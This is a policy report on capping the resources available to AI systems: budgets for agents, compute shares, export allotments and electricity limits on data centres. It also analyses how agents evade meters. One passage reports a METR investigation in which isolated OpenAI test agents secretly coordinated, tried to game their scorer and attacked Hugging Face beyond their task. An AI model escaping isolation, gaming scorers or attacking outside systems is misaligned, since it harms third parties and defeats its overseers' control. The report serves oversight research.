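An external limit is enforced by software outside the agent, which counts what the agent uses and blocks further requests once the budget runs out. The limit holds whatever the agent's goal is, provided that every request passes through the software. Ye and Tan favour automatic termination because many agents exist for a single task, so punishing one afterwards would achieve nothing.

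A simple external meter that checks usage only after each answer can let an agent exceed its token limit, because the length of an answer is not known until the model finishes it. An agent that has used 95,000 of its 100,000 tokens could start a 20,000-token answer and finish at 115,000. To enforce the limit exactly, the meter has to reserve enough tokens for the longest possible answer before the model begins, and lower the maximum length or refuse the request if too few tokens remain.

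An external limit does not remove any incentive an agent has to acquire more resources. If its goal rewards extra resources, the agent benefits from any way around the meter, so the operator also has to control which networks and accounts it can reach. A limit built into the agent's goals would reduce that incentive if developers could instil it reliably. Using both makes sense, but only the external limit can serve as a cap that an inspector could check.

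### What the budget has to count

Ye and Tan define a budget as several limits that apply at once, and the task ends when the agent exhausts any of them. Their example allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to other software, 10 rounds of work and $5 of outside spending, and it also limits time. A safety budget would also have to cover energy, materials and credentials, which are the passwords and keys that give access to accounts. The table shows such a budget for an imaginary agent that designs and orders a prototype sensor.

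| Resource | Illustrative limit | What counts | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 million | Everything the model reads or writes, including in sub-agents | The service that runs the model |
| Money | $300 | Gross spending, including any money the agent earns | Bank or card issuer |
| Chip-hours | 10 H100-hours | Owned, rented and borrowed chips | Cloud account or data centre |
| Energy | 20 kWh | Chips and any machines the agent operates | Electricity meter, or an estimate from chip-hours |
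| Physical materials | 2 kg from an approved list | Goods bought, made or moved on the agent's orders | Supplier or warehouse |
| Credentials | Three, each for one purpose | Every account or key the agent can use | The system that issues them |
| Time | 48 hours | Time since the task began, including pauses | The computer that hosts the agent |

The chip and energy limits overlap. Ten H100-hours use about 13 kilowatt-hours before cooling, at the power draw of the Amazon cluster described earlier, so the chip limit already restricts most of the energy. A separate energy limit matters mainly for agents that control furnaces, robots or other machines.

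Tokens and energy are gone once the agent uses them, but money, materials and credentials can accumulate. The operator therefore needs to limit how much of these the agent holds at any moment, as well as how much it uses. The operator should also count gross spending, so that an agent cannot earn $10,000, spend it all and report a net cost of zero. Limiting the number of credentials works badly, because one key might open a single spreadsheet and another a company's entire cloud account. Each credential needs a defined purpose and an expiry date.

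Weight is a similarly poor guide to the danger of physical materials, since two kilograms of some chemicals are more dangerous than two kilograms of screws. A list of approved goods is more useful, with a person approving anything not on it. Today's agents obtain materials mostly by ordering them, so limits on their spending and suppliers control much of what they can acquire. An agent that ran a mine or a factory could obtain materials without buying them, so its operator would have to measure what entered and left the site.

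The budget should cover every resource whose use the agent directs, whoever owns it or pays for it. Rented chips count at the same rate as chips the operator owns. Tokens used on a free online model also count, as does a computer that someone has agreed to lend. The agent's allowance for using computers without their owners' consent should be zero. The operator's meter is least likely to record this unauthorized use, so enforcing the limit depends on restricting the agent's access to outside systems and on the computer's owner noticing the intrusion.

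A fixed token limit also restricts a model less as the software around the model improves. When the AI Security Institute refined the tools and instructions it gave one model, the model reached a 25% success rate on a set of hacking tasks with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. An operator who had set a limit just low enough to prevent that success rate would then have had to cut the limit to about an eighth of its original level.

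Tight budgets can make agents fail at useful work. The loss in performance depends on the task and is sometimes small. Ye and Tan cite research by Liu and colleagues in which a larger budget for using tools did not by itself improve agents' performance. The agents needed some awareness of the budget to use it well.

### When every agent stays within budget

Suppose an agent has $5 and 10 H100-hours, and may create 20 sub-agents with budgets as large as its own. Each sub-agent may do the same, and so may the sub-agents it creates. After three generations there are 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421 agents. Together they can spend about $42,000 and use about 84,000 H100-hours without any agent exceeding its own budget. At full speed, one agent's 10 H100-hours amount to 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so the whole group can use about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

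Ye and Tan propose taking each sub-agent's budget out of its parent's. An agent with $5 could keep $1 and give 20 sub-agents 20 cents each, and the total would remain $5 however many generations of sub-agents followed. They report no violations of this rule in their own tests. They also compared eight major software frameworks for building agents. All eight could limit the number of rounds and the running time, but none tied a sub-agent's budget to its parent's.

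That rule covers only agents that descend from the same parent. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

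Errors in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents began looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. So they were after information, a resource that is not in the table above. Some agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, which is further evidence against relying on an agent's understanding of its limits.

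The agents also divided up the work. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to that agent. Some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the group. METR found that together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone.

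METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the detailed percentages are less reliable than the overall account. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information.

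The 70,000 messages and files average fewer than 60 per participating agent over about five days, so a limit of 100 messages per agent would not have restricted the average participant. OpenAI intended to allow no messages or files, but its isolation of the agents failed.

An operator could add up usage across all its agents, including those it launched separately, and pause them when the total reached a set level. This would catch the multiplying sub-agents in the earlier example. It might well have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because a budget big enough for a large authorised project leaves a lot of room for unauthorised work. OpenAI had planned for tens of thousands of agents, so 700 of them could have switched to the attack without raising total usage above the level OpenAI expected.

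### Law and official guidance

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not limit how much matter or energy an AI system may use. Ordinary laws on dangerous chemicals, fraud and computer intrusion apply to the people and companies that operate agents, but they restrict particular acts rather than a system's total use of resources.

Official work on agents has dealt with security and access. On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises governments, critical infrastructure operators and other businesses on the risks of agents, including risks from the other systems that an agent connects to. It has no legal force of its own.

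The AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) listed it as under deliberation. The law firm Pillsbury describes a related NIST concept paper on how to identify software agents and authorise what they do. Such standards would help with the part of an agent's budget that covers credentials. A bank or cloud provider would also need a reliable way to identify an agent before it could add up that agent's spending across several accounts.

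## Compute allotments for companies and countries

An allotment can set the total compute that a company or country may have, or how the holder divides it. It is harder to evade than a ceiling on single training runs or a budget for single agents, because it covers everything the holder does with its chips. The most detailed plan for dividing a company's compute is still a proposal. The closest thing to an adopted allotment for countries is an American export rule of January 2025, which the next administration abandoned four months later.

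### Dividing a company's compute

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. A week later, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier* in response. The group wrote it in about a week and calls it tentative.

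The plan would require each frontier AI company to spend at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. The project assumes that the remaining 5% would go to capability research, meaning the training, experiments and AI assistance that produce stronger models.

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents and now uses half to serve customers and half for capability research. The table shows how many it could use for each purpose under different rules.

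| Rule | Outside customers | Published safety research | Capability research | Capability research if the fleet doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50,000 | None required | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 70% for customers, no safety minimum | At least 70,000 | None required | Up to 30,000 | Up to 60,000 |
| 70% for customers, 25% for safety | At least 70,000 | At least 25,000 | Up to 5,000 | Up to 10,000 |
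| 100% for customers | All chips in use | None | None | None |
| Fixed limit of 5,000 on capability research | Company's choice | Company's choice | Up to 5,000 | Up to 5,000 |

The customer minimum alone cuts capability research by 40%, and adding the safety minimum brings the cut to 90%. The plan therefore depends heavily on whether the 25% really goes to safety. In its modelling, the project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of the company's compute on capability research, which makes the effective cut 80% in this example. Progress would not necessarily slow by the same percentage, since research also depends on people and ideas.

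The company might not have enough customers to use 70,000 chips. If demand stayed at 50,000 chips and the percentages applied only to chips in use, the company could run about 71,000 in all, with 3,600 for capability research, and would have to switch off its other chips. If the percentages applied to every chip it owned, it would have to cut its prices or sell chips to comply.

### Starting with a pause

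As a first step, the project suggests setting the customer minimum at 100%. The company could not train new models, and any chips its customers did not need would stand idle. This amounts to a pause, with the advantage that auditors would need to recognise only one kind of permitted work. The project sees it as a stopgap until a rule permitting some training is ready.

The pause would still have gaps. A company that expected it could use its chips beforehand to generate training data for later, and its engineers could keep finding ways to serve customers with less compute. The project would like to allow safety research during the pause, but that would bring back the problem of distinguishing safety research from capability research.

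### Why customer data is off limits

Serving customers can also help to train the next model. If the 70,000 customer chips ran a model with 10^11 active parameters at 40% of their rated speed, they could process about 12 trillion tokens a day, twelve times the amount of synthetic text in the earlier teacher-student example. If the company were free to train on its customers' conversations, the chips that the rule had moved from research to customer service would still be collecting research material.

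A company could also deliberately obtain training data using compute that is recorded as serving customers. An outside firm could buy inference from the company, have the model attempt thousands of programming problems, grade the attempts and sell the best ones back as training data.

The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers. Companies could still learn from customers in other ways, such as by reading complaints and deciding what to fix. But they would lose data that could improve their models in ways unrelated to danger, such as corrections to a model's Portuguese.

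### Publication in place of a judge

A rule that reserves compute for safety research would normally need someone to decide what qualifies. According to the project, a regulator would probably do this badly, because companies know far more about their own work and most research serves both safety and capabilities. For example, a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning could help people catch deception and help engineers build a stronger model.

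Auditors would instead check that the company had published the work. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay for all the compute and give the results to its competitors. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to independent safety organisations.

This incentive is weaker than it looks, because the company has to spend the 25% on published research whatever the subject. A capability result still helps the company that found it, even if rivals benefit equally, while pure safety work may bring in no money. A market leader would hesitate to help its rivals catch up, but a company in third place might not. Publication also spreads any capability gains to developers in countries with no such rule.

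The project would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum towards 25% only if the results looked good. At 5%, the company in the example could still use 25,000 chips for capability research, so the early stage would halve that research and the 90% cut would come later.

Requiring companies to publish everything could also make the safety work less useful. Researchers would avoid experimenting on the company's real production code if they had to publish it, and would study something less relevant. The project would therefore let companies withhold some code with prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. A company could use any of these exceptions to hide a useful discovery, although the auditors would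 see the full records and be instructed to make sure that any capability progress was published.

### Percentages and fixed amounts

A limit set as a percentage of a company's fleet rises as the fleet grows. If the company doubled its fleet to 200,000 H100-equivalents, its 5% allotment for capability research would rise from 5,000 to 10,000. With a fleet of a million, it would have 50,000 for capability research, as many as before the rule. If it doubled its fleet every year, it would reach a million in a little over three years. Under a fixed limit, it would still have 5,000 at that point, or 0.5% of its fleet.

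The AI Futures Project lists fixed limits as an option but builds its plan on percentages, which the government would adjust after measuring what the newest models can do. It concedes that a constant percentage provides most of its extra time early, while models are relatively weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models could help with safety work, so it would ultimately prefer a limit on each company's assessed risk. But compute shares treat all frontier companies alike, which would make it harder for a government to use them against a company it disliked.

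Percentages also tie research to sales. A company would need 14 more chips serving customers and five more on safety for each chip it added to capability research. That favours companies with popular products. A new laboratory with 10,000 chips and no customers could do hardly any research of its own if the law classed it as a frontier company.

A fixed allotment for each company would be better for new companies than a percentage, but it would reward a company for splitting in two, since each half could claim a full allotment. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to count parent companies and subsidiaries as one company. Under a percentage allotment, a company would gain nothing by splitting, because 5% of each half adds up to 5% of the whole.

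Either kind of limit needs an accounting period. A company could use five percent of a year's compute by running 5,000 chips all year or by running its entire fleet of 100,000 for 18 days. Both come to about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of rated speed, but the second would let the company finish a large model in under three weeks. A daily limit would prevent this. The shares also have to be measured in compute, not in number of chips, or the company would assign its fastest chips to capability research.

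Even the smallest share in the table, 5,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough to exceed MIRI's proposed training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in six days. The AI Futures Project wants to slow the whole industry's progress, and a government that also wanted to forbid models above a certain size would need a separate ceiling.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration to keep the most advanced models and the largest clusters away from China and other adversaries, and to preserve American leadership. The rule set no limit on chips in the United States, so it could have moved compute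 between countries without reducing the total.

The rule measured chips in total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is the same at either precision. TPP therefore avoids much of the problem that number precision causes for a ceiling in FLOP.

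The bureau sorted the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, faced few restrictions. Companies based there could generally import chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- Macau and 22 countries, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, remained under the existing strict controls. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists them all.
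- Every other country, from India to Switzerland, received an allotment.

The official text of that allotment is in the eCFR's *Regional stability*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. It allows each country a total of 790,000,000 TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Chips delivered before 2025 do not count. The bureau would normally approve licences below that limit, and its policy was to deny them above it. A country that gave the US government suitable assurances could receive up to twice as much, or about 100,000 H100s. In July 2025 the list of countries with the higher allotment was still empty, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

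The bureau said the allotment would let countries develop any model short of the frontier. But if a country had put all 50,000 chips in one cluster and run them at 40% of their rated speed, it could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more compute than that, appeared a month after the rule. The allotment would therefore have kept such a country behind the frontier only if frontier developers kept increasing their training compute.

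Small orders could also have let a country far exceed its limit. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces an exception that let each recipient buy up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The official text counts only licensed chips towards a country's total, so these orders would apparently not have counted. Thirty buyers ordering the maximum could have imported as many chips in one year as the country's allotment allowed in three.

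Companies could also apply for validated status by meeting security requirements, and their chips then came under separate limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that these chips did not count against the host country's allotment. According to the rule as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, a company with the widest permission could place at most 25% of its AI compute outside the allied group and at most 7% in any one country there. An American company with this permission also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States.

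The company and national limits could differ widely in the same country. An American company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 in India, though India's entire allotment was 50,000. If the company doubled its compute, its limit in India would have risen to 140,000, while the national allotment stayed the same. People in a country that had used up its allotment could still use AI models over the internet, because the rule placed no new restrictions on that.

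### Which export rules apply now

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The country limits never took practical effect, so there is no experience to show how well they would have worked.

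The allotments stayed in the regulations after the policy ended. The eCFR still contained the 790,000,000 TPP allotment on 8 June 2026, and a copy that CustomsMobile checked on 26 August still included the instruction to calculate TPP separately for each country with an allotment. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement, but the administration enforces it only for a group of countries that includes China. The allotment is therefore not enforced for countries such as India or Switzerland.

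In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) loosened its rules for exporting some chips to China and Macau. It now considers licences case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, falls within both limits. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

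### Capping chip production

A government could also limit the number of chips that factories make. The AI Futures Project mentions controlling the supply of compute, possibly through the Defense Production Act, which gives the US president powers over industry, but does not develop the idea. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips and restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to keep chips in the monitoring system.

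In an invented example, if the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and a production cap let factories add 5 million a year, the stock would grow by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. If each chip lasted five years, the stock would level off at 25 million. The cap would have to count H100-equivalents, because a limit on the number of chips would encourage manufacturers to make each one faster.

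A cap on the production of advanced chips would be relatively easy to check because few companies can make them. But it would not affect chips already in use or determine who got the new ones. With fewer chips for sale, prices would rise, and the richest AI companies could outbid hospitals and universities. Frontier training might then continue with little change while other users had too few chips.

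Over the long run, a production cap has a clear advantage over a rule that only divides compute, because it limits how many chips can accumulate. Under the 70/25/5 split, a company can keep adding chips for its customers and switch them all to training on the day the rule ends. The AI Futures Project calls this build-up "dry tinder" and worries about it mainly under long international agreements. A production cap would also make percentages work more like fixed allotments, since 5% of a fleet that has stopped growing is a fixed amount.

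### Who would be exempt

Every allotment scheme must specify who falls outside it. The Diffusion Rule exempted the United States and gave generous terms to the closest US allies and to validated companies, so its country limits fell mainly on buyers that were neither from a favored country nor approved for their security arrangements. The AI Futures Project's percentages apply to frontier AI companies, so a law based on them would have to define "frontier" and specify whether a military laboratory counts as a company.

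Miotti would let only one laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), exceed his ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Scientists from all the treaty's members would work there in closed facilities on an isolated network. With a cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 40% of rated speed, MAGIC could train a model with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, 250 times the limit for everyone else. Miotti sets no ceiling for MAGIC, which could build powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. Bilge's plan is stricter because its ban on the largest models would also apply to the joint laboratory.

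MAGIC would also set the ceiling for everyone else and certify the regulators who supervise smaller models. Miotti proposes a single laboratory so that it could study dangerous systems without competitors pushing it to hurry. However, a laboratory that sets its rivals' limits has an interest in keeping them low. Outsiders would also find it hard to challenge its technical judgement, because only its staff would have worked with such systems. Having a separate body set the ceiling would remove the conflict of interest, but outsiders would still find it hard to challenge the laboratory's judgement.

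Scher and colleagues list a joint global project as one alternative to their own agreement, but reject it. They argue that an international laboratory would not know how to make a superintelligence safe, because nobody yet does.

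## Electricity limits on data centres

Developers of large data centres normally need permission to draw power from the grid, so a government can limit computing there without counting chips or examining models. Several governments have done so, mostly to protect the electricity supply, household bills and water. How much these rules restrain AI depends on how much computation can be done per unit of electricity.

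### From megawatt-hours to FLOP

Suppose an H100 draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of cooling and other overhead, and runs at 40% of its rated speed. Each second it performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP and uses 1,000 joules, or 4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. A training run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes 2.5 × 10^12 joules, or about 700 megawatt-hours. One kilowatt is a fairly low estimate. The Amazon cluster described earlier is rated at 1.275 kilowatts per chip before cooling, which would raise the total to about 885 megawatt-hours.

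| Training run | Energy | Average power if the run takes 90 days | Energy if chips do twice as much per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 GWh | 0.32 MW | 0.35 GWh |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 GWh | 3.2 MW | 3.5 GWh |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 GWh | 32 MW | 35 GWh |
| 10^27 FLOP | 690 GWh | 320 MW | 350 GWh |

With 70,000 megawatt-hours a year, a company could complete one run of 10^26 FLOP. The run would take almost the whole year on an 8-megawatt connection, but only 36 days on an 80-megawatt one. More efficient chips allow more compute under both kinds of limit, so a regulator who wanted to hold compute constant would have to halve the allowance each time FLOP per joule doubled.

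Electricity is also too coarse a measure for the lowest compute caps. Grid rules usually apply only to loads of tens of megawatts or more. A run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP needs about a third of a megawatt for three months, and the sixteen chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored draw 16 kilowatts, which many ordinary buildings can supply.

### Connections, permits and emergency cuts

Before a large site connects, the grid operator studies whether the lines and power stations can supply it. It may then offer less power than the developer wanted, or make the developer wait for new lines. Texas set rules for this process in *S.B. No. 6*, which the governor signed in June 2025. The law applies to new or expanded connections above 75 megawatts, though the state's Public Utility Commission may lower that threshold. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for a first study, show that they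 control the land and commit money towards the transmission lines. They must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to drop this one, because grid planners could otherwise count the same project twice.

None of this sets a maximum. A site at the threshold could power 75,000 H100s and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 39 days. The charges are not much of a deterrent either. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter the state's first group study. A 75-megawatt site would have to put up $3.75 million at that rate, while its 75,000 H100s would cost about $2.3 billion at the 2025 price given earlier.

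The same law lets the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, reduce a site's power in an emergency. When supply is so short that ERCOT has to cut customers off to prevent a wider blackout, large sites must accept cuts too. This rule covers sites connected after 2025, except critical industrial and natural gas facilities. These sites must have the equipment for cutting their power in place before they connect. Once the grid's market reserves have run out, ERCOT can also require a site with enough backup generation to switch to it or reduce demand. A separate voluntary programme, as Utility Dive explains, lets sites of 75 megawatts or more offer reductions in advance. They get at least 24 hours' notice.

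These cuts would barely slow AI development. A 75-megawatt site that lost all its power for 20 hours in a year would go without 1,500 megawatt-hours, enough for about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is twice MIRI's ceiling but only 0.2% of what the site could compute in the year. An interrupted training run can resume from its last saved copy, and a site with enough backup power would not have to stop.

A city can also stop a project by refusing permission to build, and an environmental agency can do so by refusing an air pollution permit. Air pollution permits matter for AI because a data centre that burns gas to make its own electricity may not need the grid operator's consent but will usually need one of these permits.

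### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection through ERCOT, and no project was to move forward until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) attributes the order to a connection queue of 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centres made up about 90% of the queue. At a kilowatt per chip, their share would power more than 400 million H100s, so developers will probably never build most of these projects.

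The order did not distinguish between AI, cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage, and it had no minimum size. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identifies two likely gaps: about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, and sites that generate all their own power without connecting to the grid. ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", the group study meant to work out how much power each large project could have. According to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), the order could delay about 300 large data centres but did not affect many other projects.

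In September Abbott extended the pause by asking the state's environmental regulator not to approve any data centres until the audit was finished. The regulator resumed work after the November election, saying it had heard that the audit was complete. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites Politico as reporting that the regulator had already issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. But the audit seems not to have been finished. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that ERCOT planned to complete it by 10 December and present the findings a week later.

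A second pause may follow, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott and takes office on 19 January 2027, has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes stricter rules. In Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, an investor cites an interview in which she said the moratorium would apply to new permits but not to projects that already had them. The legislature sits until May, so the pause could last several months.

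### The moratorium bill in Congress

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres. AI safety is one of its stated purposes, and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill is still a proposal, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

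The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", but does not define that phrase. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one rack of servers. Two of the eight-chip units in the Amazon cluster would together exceed that rack threshold. The second test makes the law easier to enforce, because an inspector can check cables and pipes without knowing what the computers do. However, it would also cover a liquid-cooled supercomputer used only to model the climate.

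The bill would ban both starting and continuing construction, so it would stop half-built sites that a freeze on new permits would not affect. Congress could lift the moratorium only by passing laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers from displacement, and let affected communities reject a data centre. One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Because these conditions are broad and the moratorium has no expiry date, it could last for many years.

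Existing data centres could keep training models of any size. The bill bans "upgrading" them but does not specify whether that includes replacing old chips. If so, the bill would nearly freeze the country's AI compute. If not, owners could keep adding compute by installing more efficient chips.

### Ireland and Singapore

Irish data centres use more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to judge new applications partly by their location, their on-site generation and their ability to cut demand. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, then indicated that it did not expect to connect more data centres around Dublin until about 2028. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a new policy that gave data centres a way to connect again. Most of the electricity used by large new data centres must eventually come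 from new renewable projects in Ireland. To connect, they must also provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the demand they request, whereas a developer in Texas might build a power plant to avoid the grid rules.

Singapore, which has little spare land or energy, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and ended the pause in 2022. It then held a competition for a fixed amount of capacity, with energy efficiency among the criteria, and in 2023 awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators. In 2024 the government announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more. Singapore's scheme is the closest of these cases to an allotment, although it allocates megawatts and the winners may run any kind of computing. The first 80 megawatts could power 80,000 H100s. If the four operators pooled these chips, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days.

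### What these limits do to AI development

A pause on new sites takes years to affect the largest training runs, because so much capacity is already being built. Zeitlin cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that Texas has about 25 gigawatts of projects under construction and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits. At a kilowatt per chip, 25 gigawatts would support 25 million H100s, which could reach Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in 28 hours. No single company will control all of that capacity, and some of it will be used for other work. Modo's US research lead told Zeitlin that if the moratorium spares permitted projects, developers should worry more about getting enough chips.

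Even under a strict limit on a data centre's power, the owner can choose what to run there. A company that uses a quarter of a 100-megawatt site's power for training could quadruple its training compute there by moving all other work elsewhere. If power became scarce, AI companies could probably outbid universities and ordinary cloud customers for it, so other computing would shrink before frontier training did.

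Pauses on grid connections also encourage developers to generate their own power. Within days of Abbott's order, Lahoti and Suazo (2026), in *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero*, told developers that they increasingly had to consider how much grid power a project would need, as well as whether it could connect. Mondaq suggested that developers in a hurry consider ways to start operating without ERCOT's process. Texas's S.B. 6 partly restricts this option. A large site that wants to take power directly from an existing plant generally needs the commission's approval, which may come with conditions. The rule doesn't cover a new plant that serves only the data centre and has no grid connection. A grid regulator might welcome such a plant because it doesn't reduce the power available to other customers, but it does nothing to limit AI.

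Developers can also build elsewhere. Training is easier to move than answering users' requests, because no user is waiting for a reply. While Singapore restricted new sites, data centres spread quickly in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, though cheaper land and power also attracted developers. Texas would be harder to replace. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN figure that a quarter of the planned US build-out of AI infrastructure is there. A long pause could delay developers even if every project eventually moved.

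A national moratorium would stop developers from moving data centre projects to other states, but they could still build in other countries. To prevent this, the Sanders bill would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws, which at present means nearly all of them. Since Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, the ban's effectiveness would depend partly on how far American export law applies to goods that never enter the United States.

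### The case for using the grid

Defenders of electricity limits can answer that a blunt rule with working enforcement is better than a precise rule without it. Enforcing a FLOP ceiling requires an agency that can see what chips are doing, but utilities already measure electricity in order to bill for it. Grid operators can refuse a connection, and under S.B. 6 they have equipment to cut a new site's power. Building and environmental inspectors already visit data centres. The Sanders bill would also let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

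The Texas audit supports part of this argument. The state had previously struggled to learn how much water data centres used, but KEDT reports that 95% of more than 400 projects answered a survey of over 250 questions. A developer that refused to answer could have lost its grid connection. ERCOT then asked for permission to publish individual answers, with no penalty for refusing, and by 3 December only six projects had indicated that they were willing.

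The Public Utility Commission's existing powers over data centres concern reliability and cost. Abbott's list of required information covers finance, power, water, neighbours and ownership, but not models or training runs. Troutman (2026), a law firm, expects the commission to seek wider powers over data centres when the legislature meets in January 2027. To restrain AI specifically, lawmakers would have to direct the commission to do so and give it a way to learn what the computers are doing.

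An electricity meter could still help check a separate limit on training. A site full of H100s that used 700 megawatt-hours in a month could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, even at full rated speed. An inspector could rule out a training run of 10^25 FLOP there that month from the electricity bill alone, if the chips were no more efficient than declared and the site had no other source of power.

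## Efficiency thresholds and tradable allowances

An electricity limit fixes how much a data centre may use and leaves the owner to decide how efficiently to use it. An efficiency threshold limits the electricity a site may use for each unit of work, but the total can still grow. Germany has such a threshold in law, and the EU is preparing one. Tradable allowances are meant to limit total use and encourage efficiency through a limited supply of permits, which efficient companies can sell to wasteful ones.

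### Buildings, chips and models

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site whose computers draw 10 megawatts and whose cooling and other overhead draw 2 has a PUE of 1.2, and the minimum is 1.0. A chip's efficiency is the number of FLOP it performs per joule. A model's efficiency is the energy it takes to complete a task, which depends on all three parts of this formula:

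energy per task = PUE × FLOP per task ÷ FLOP per joule

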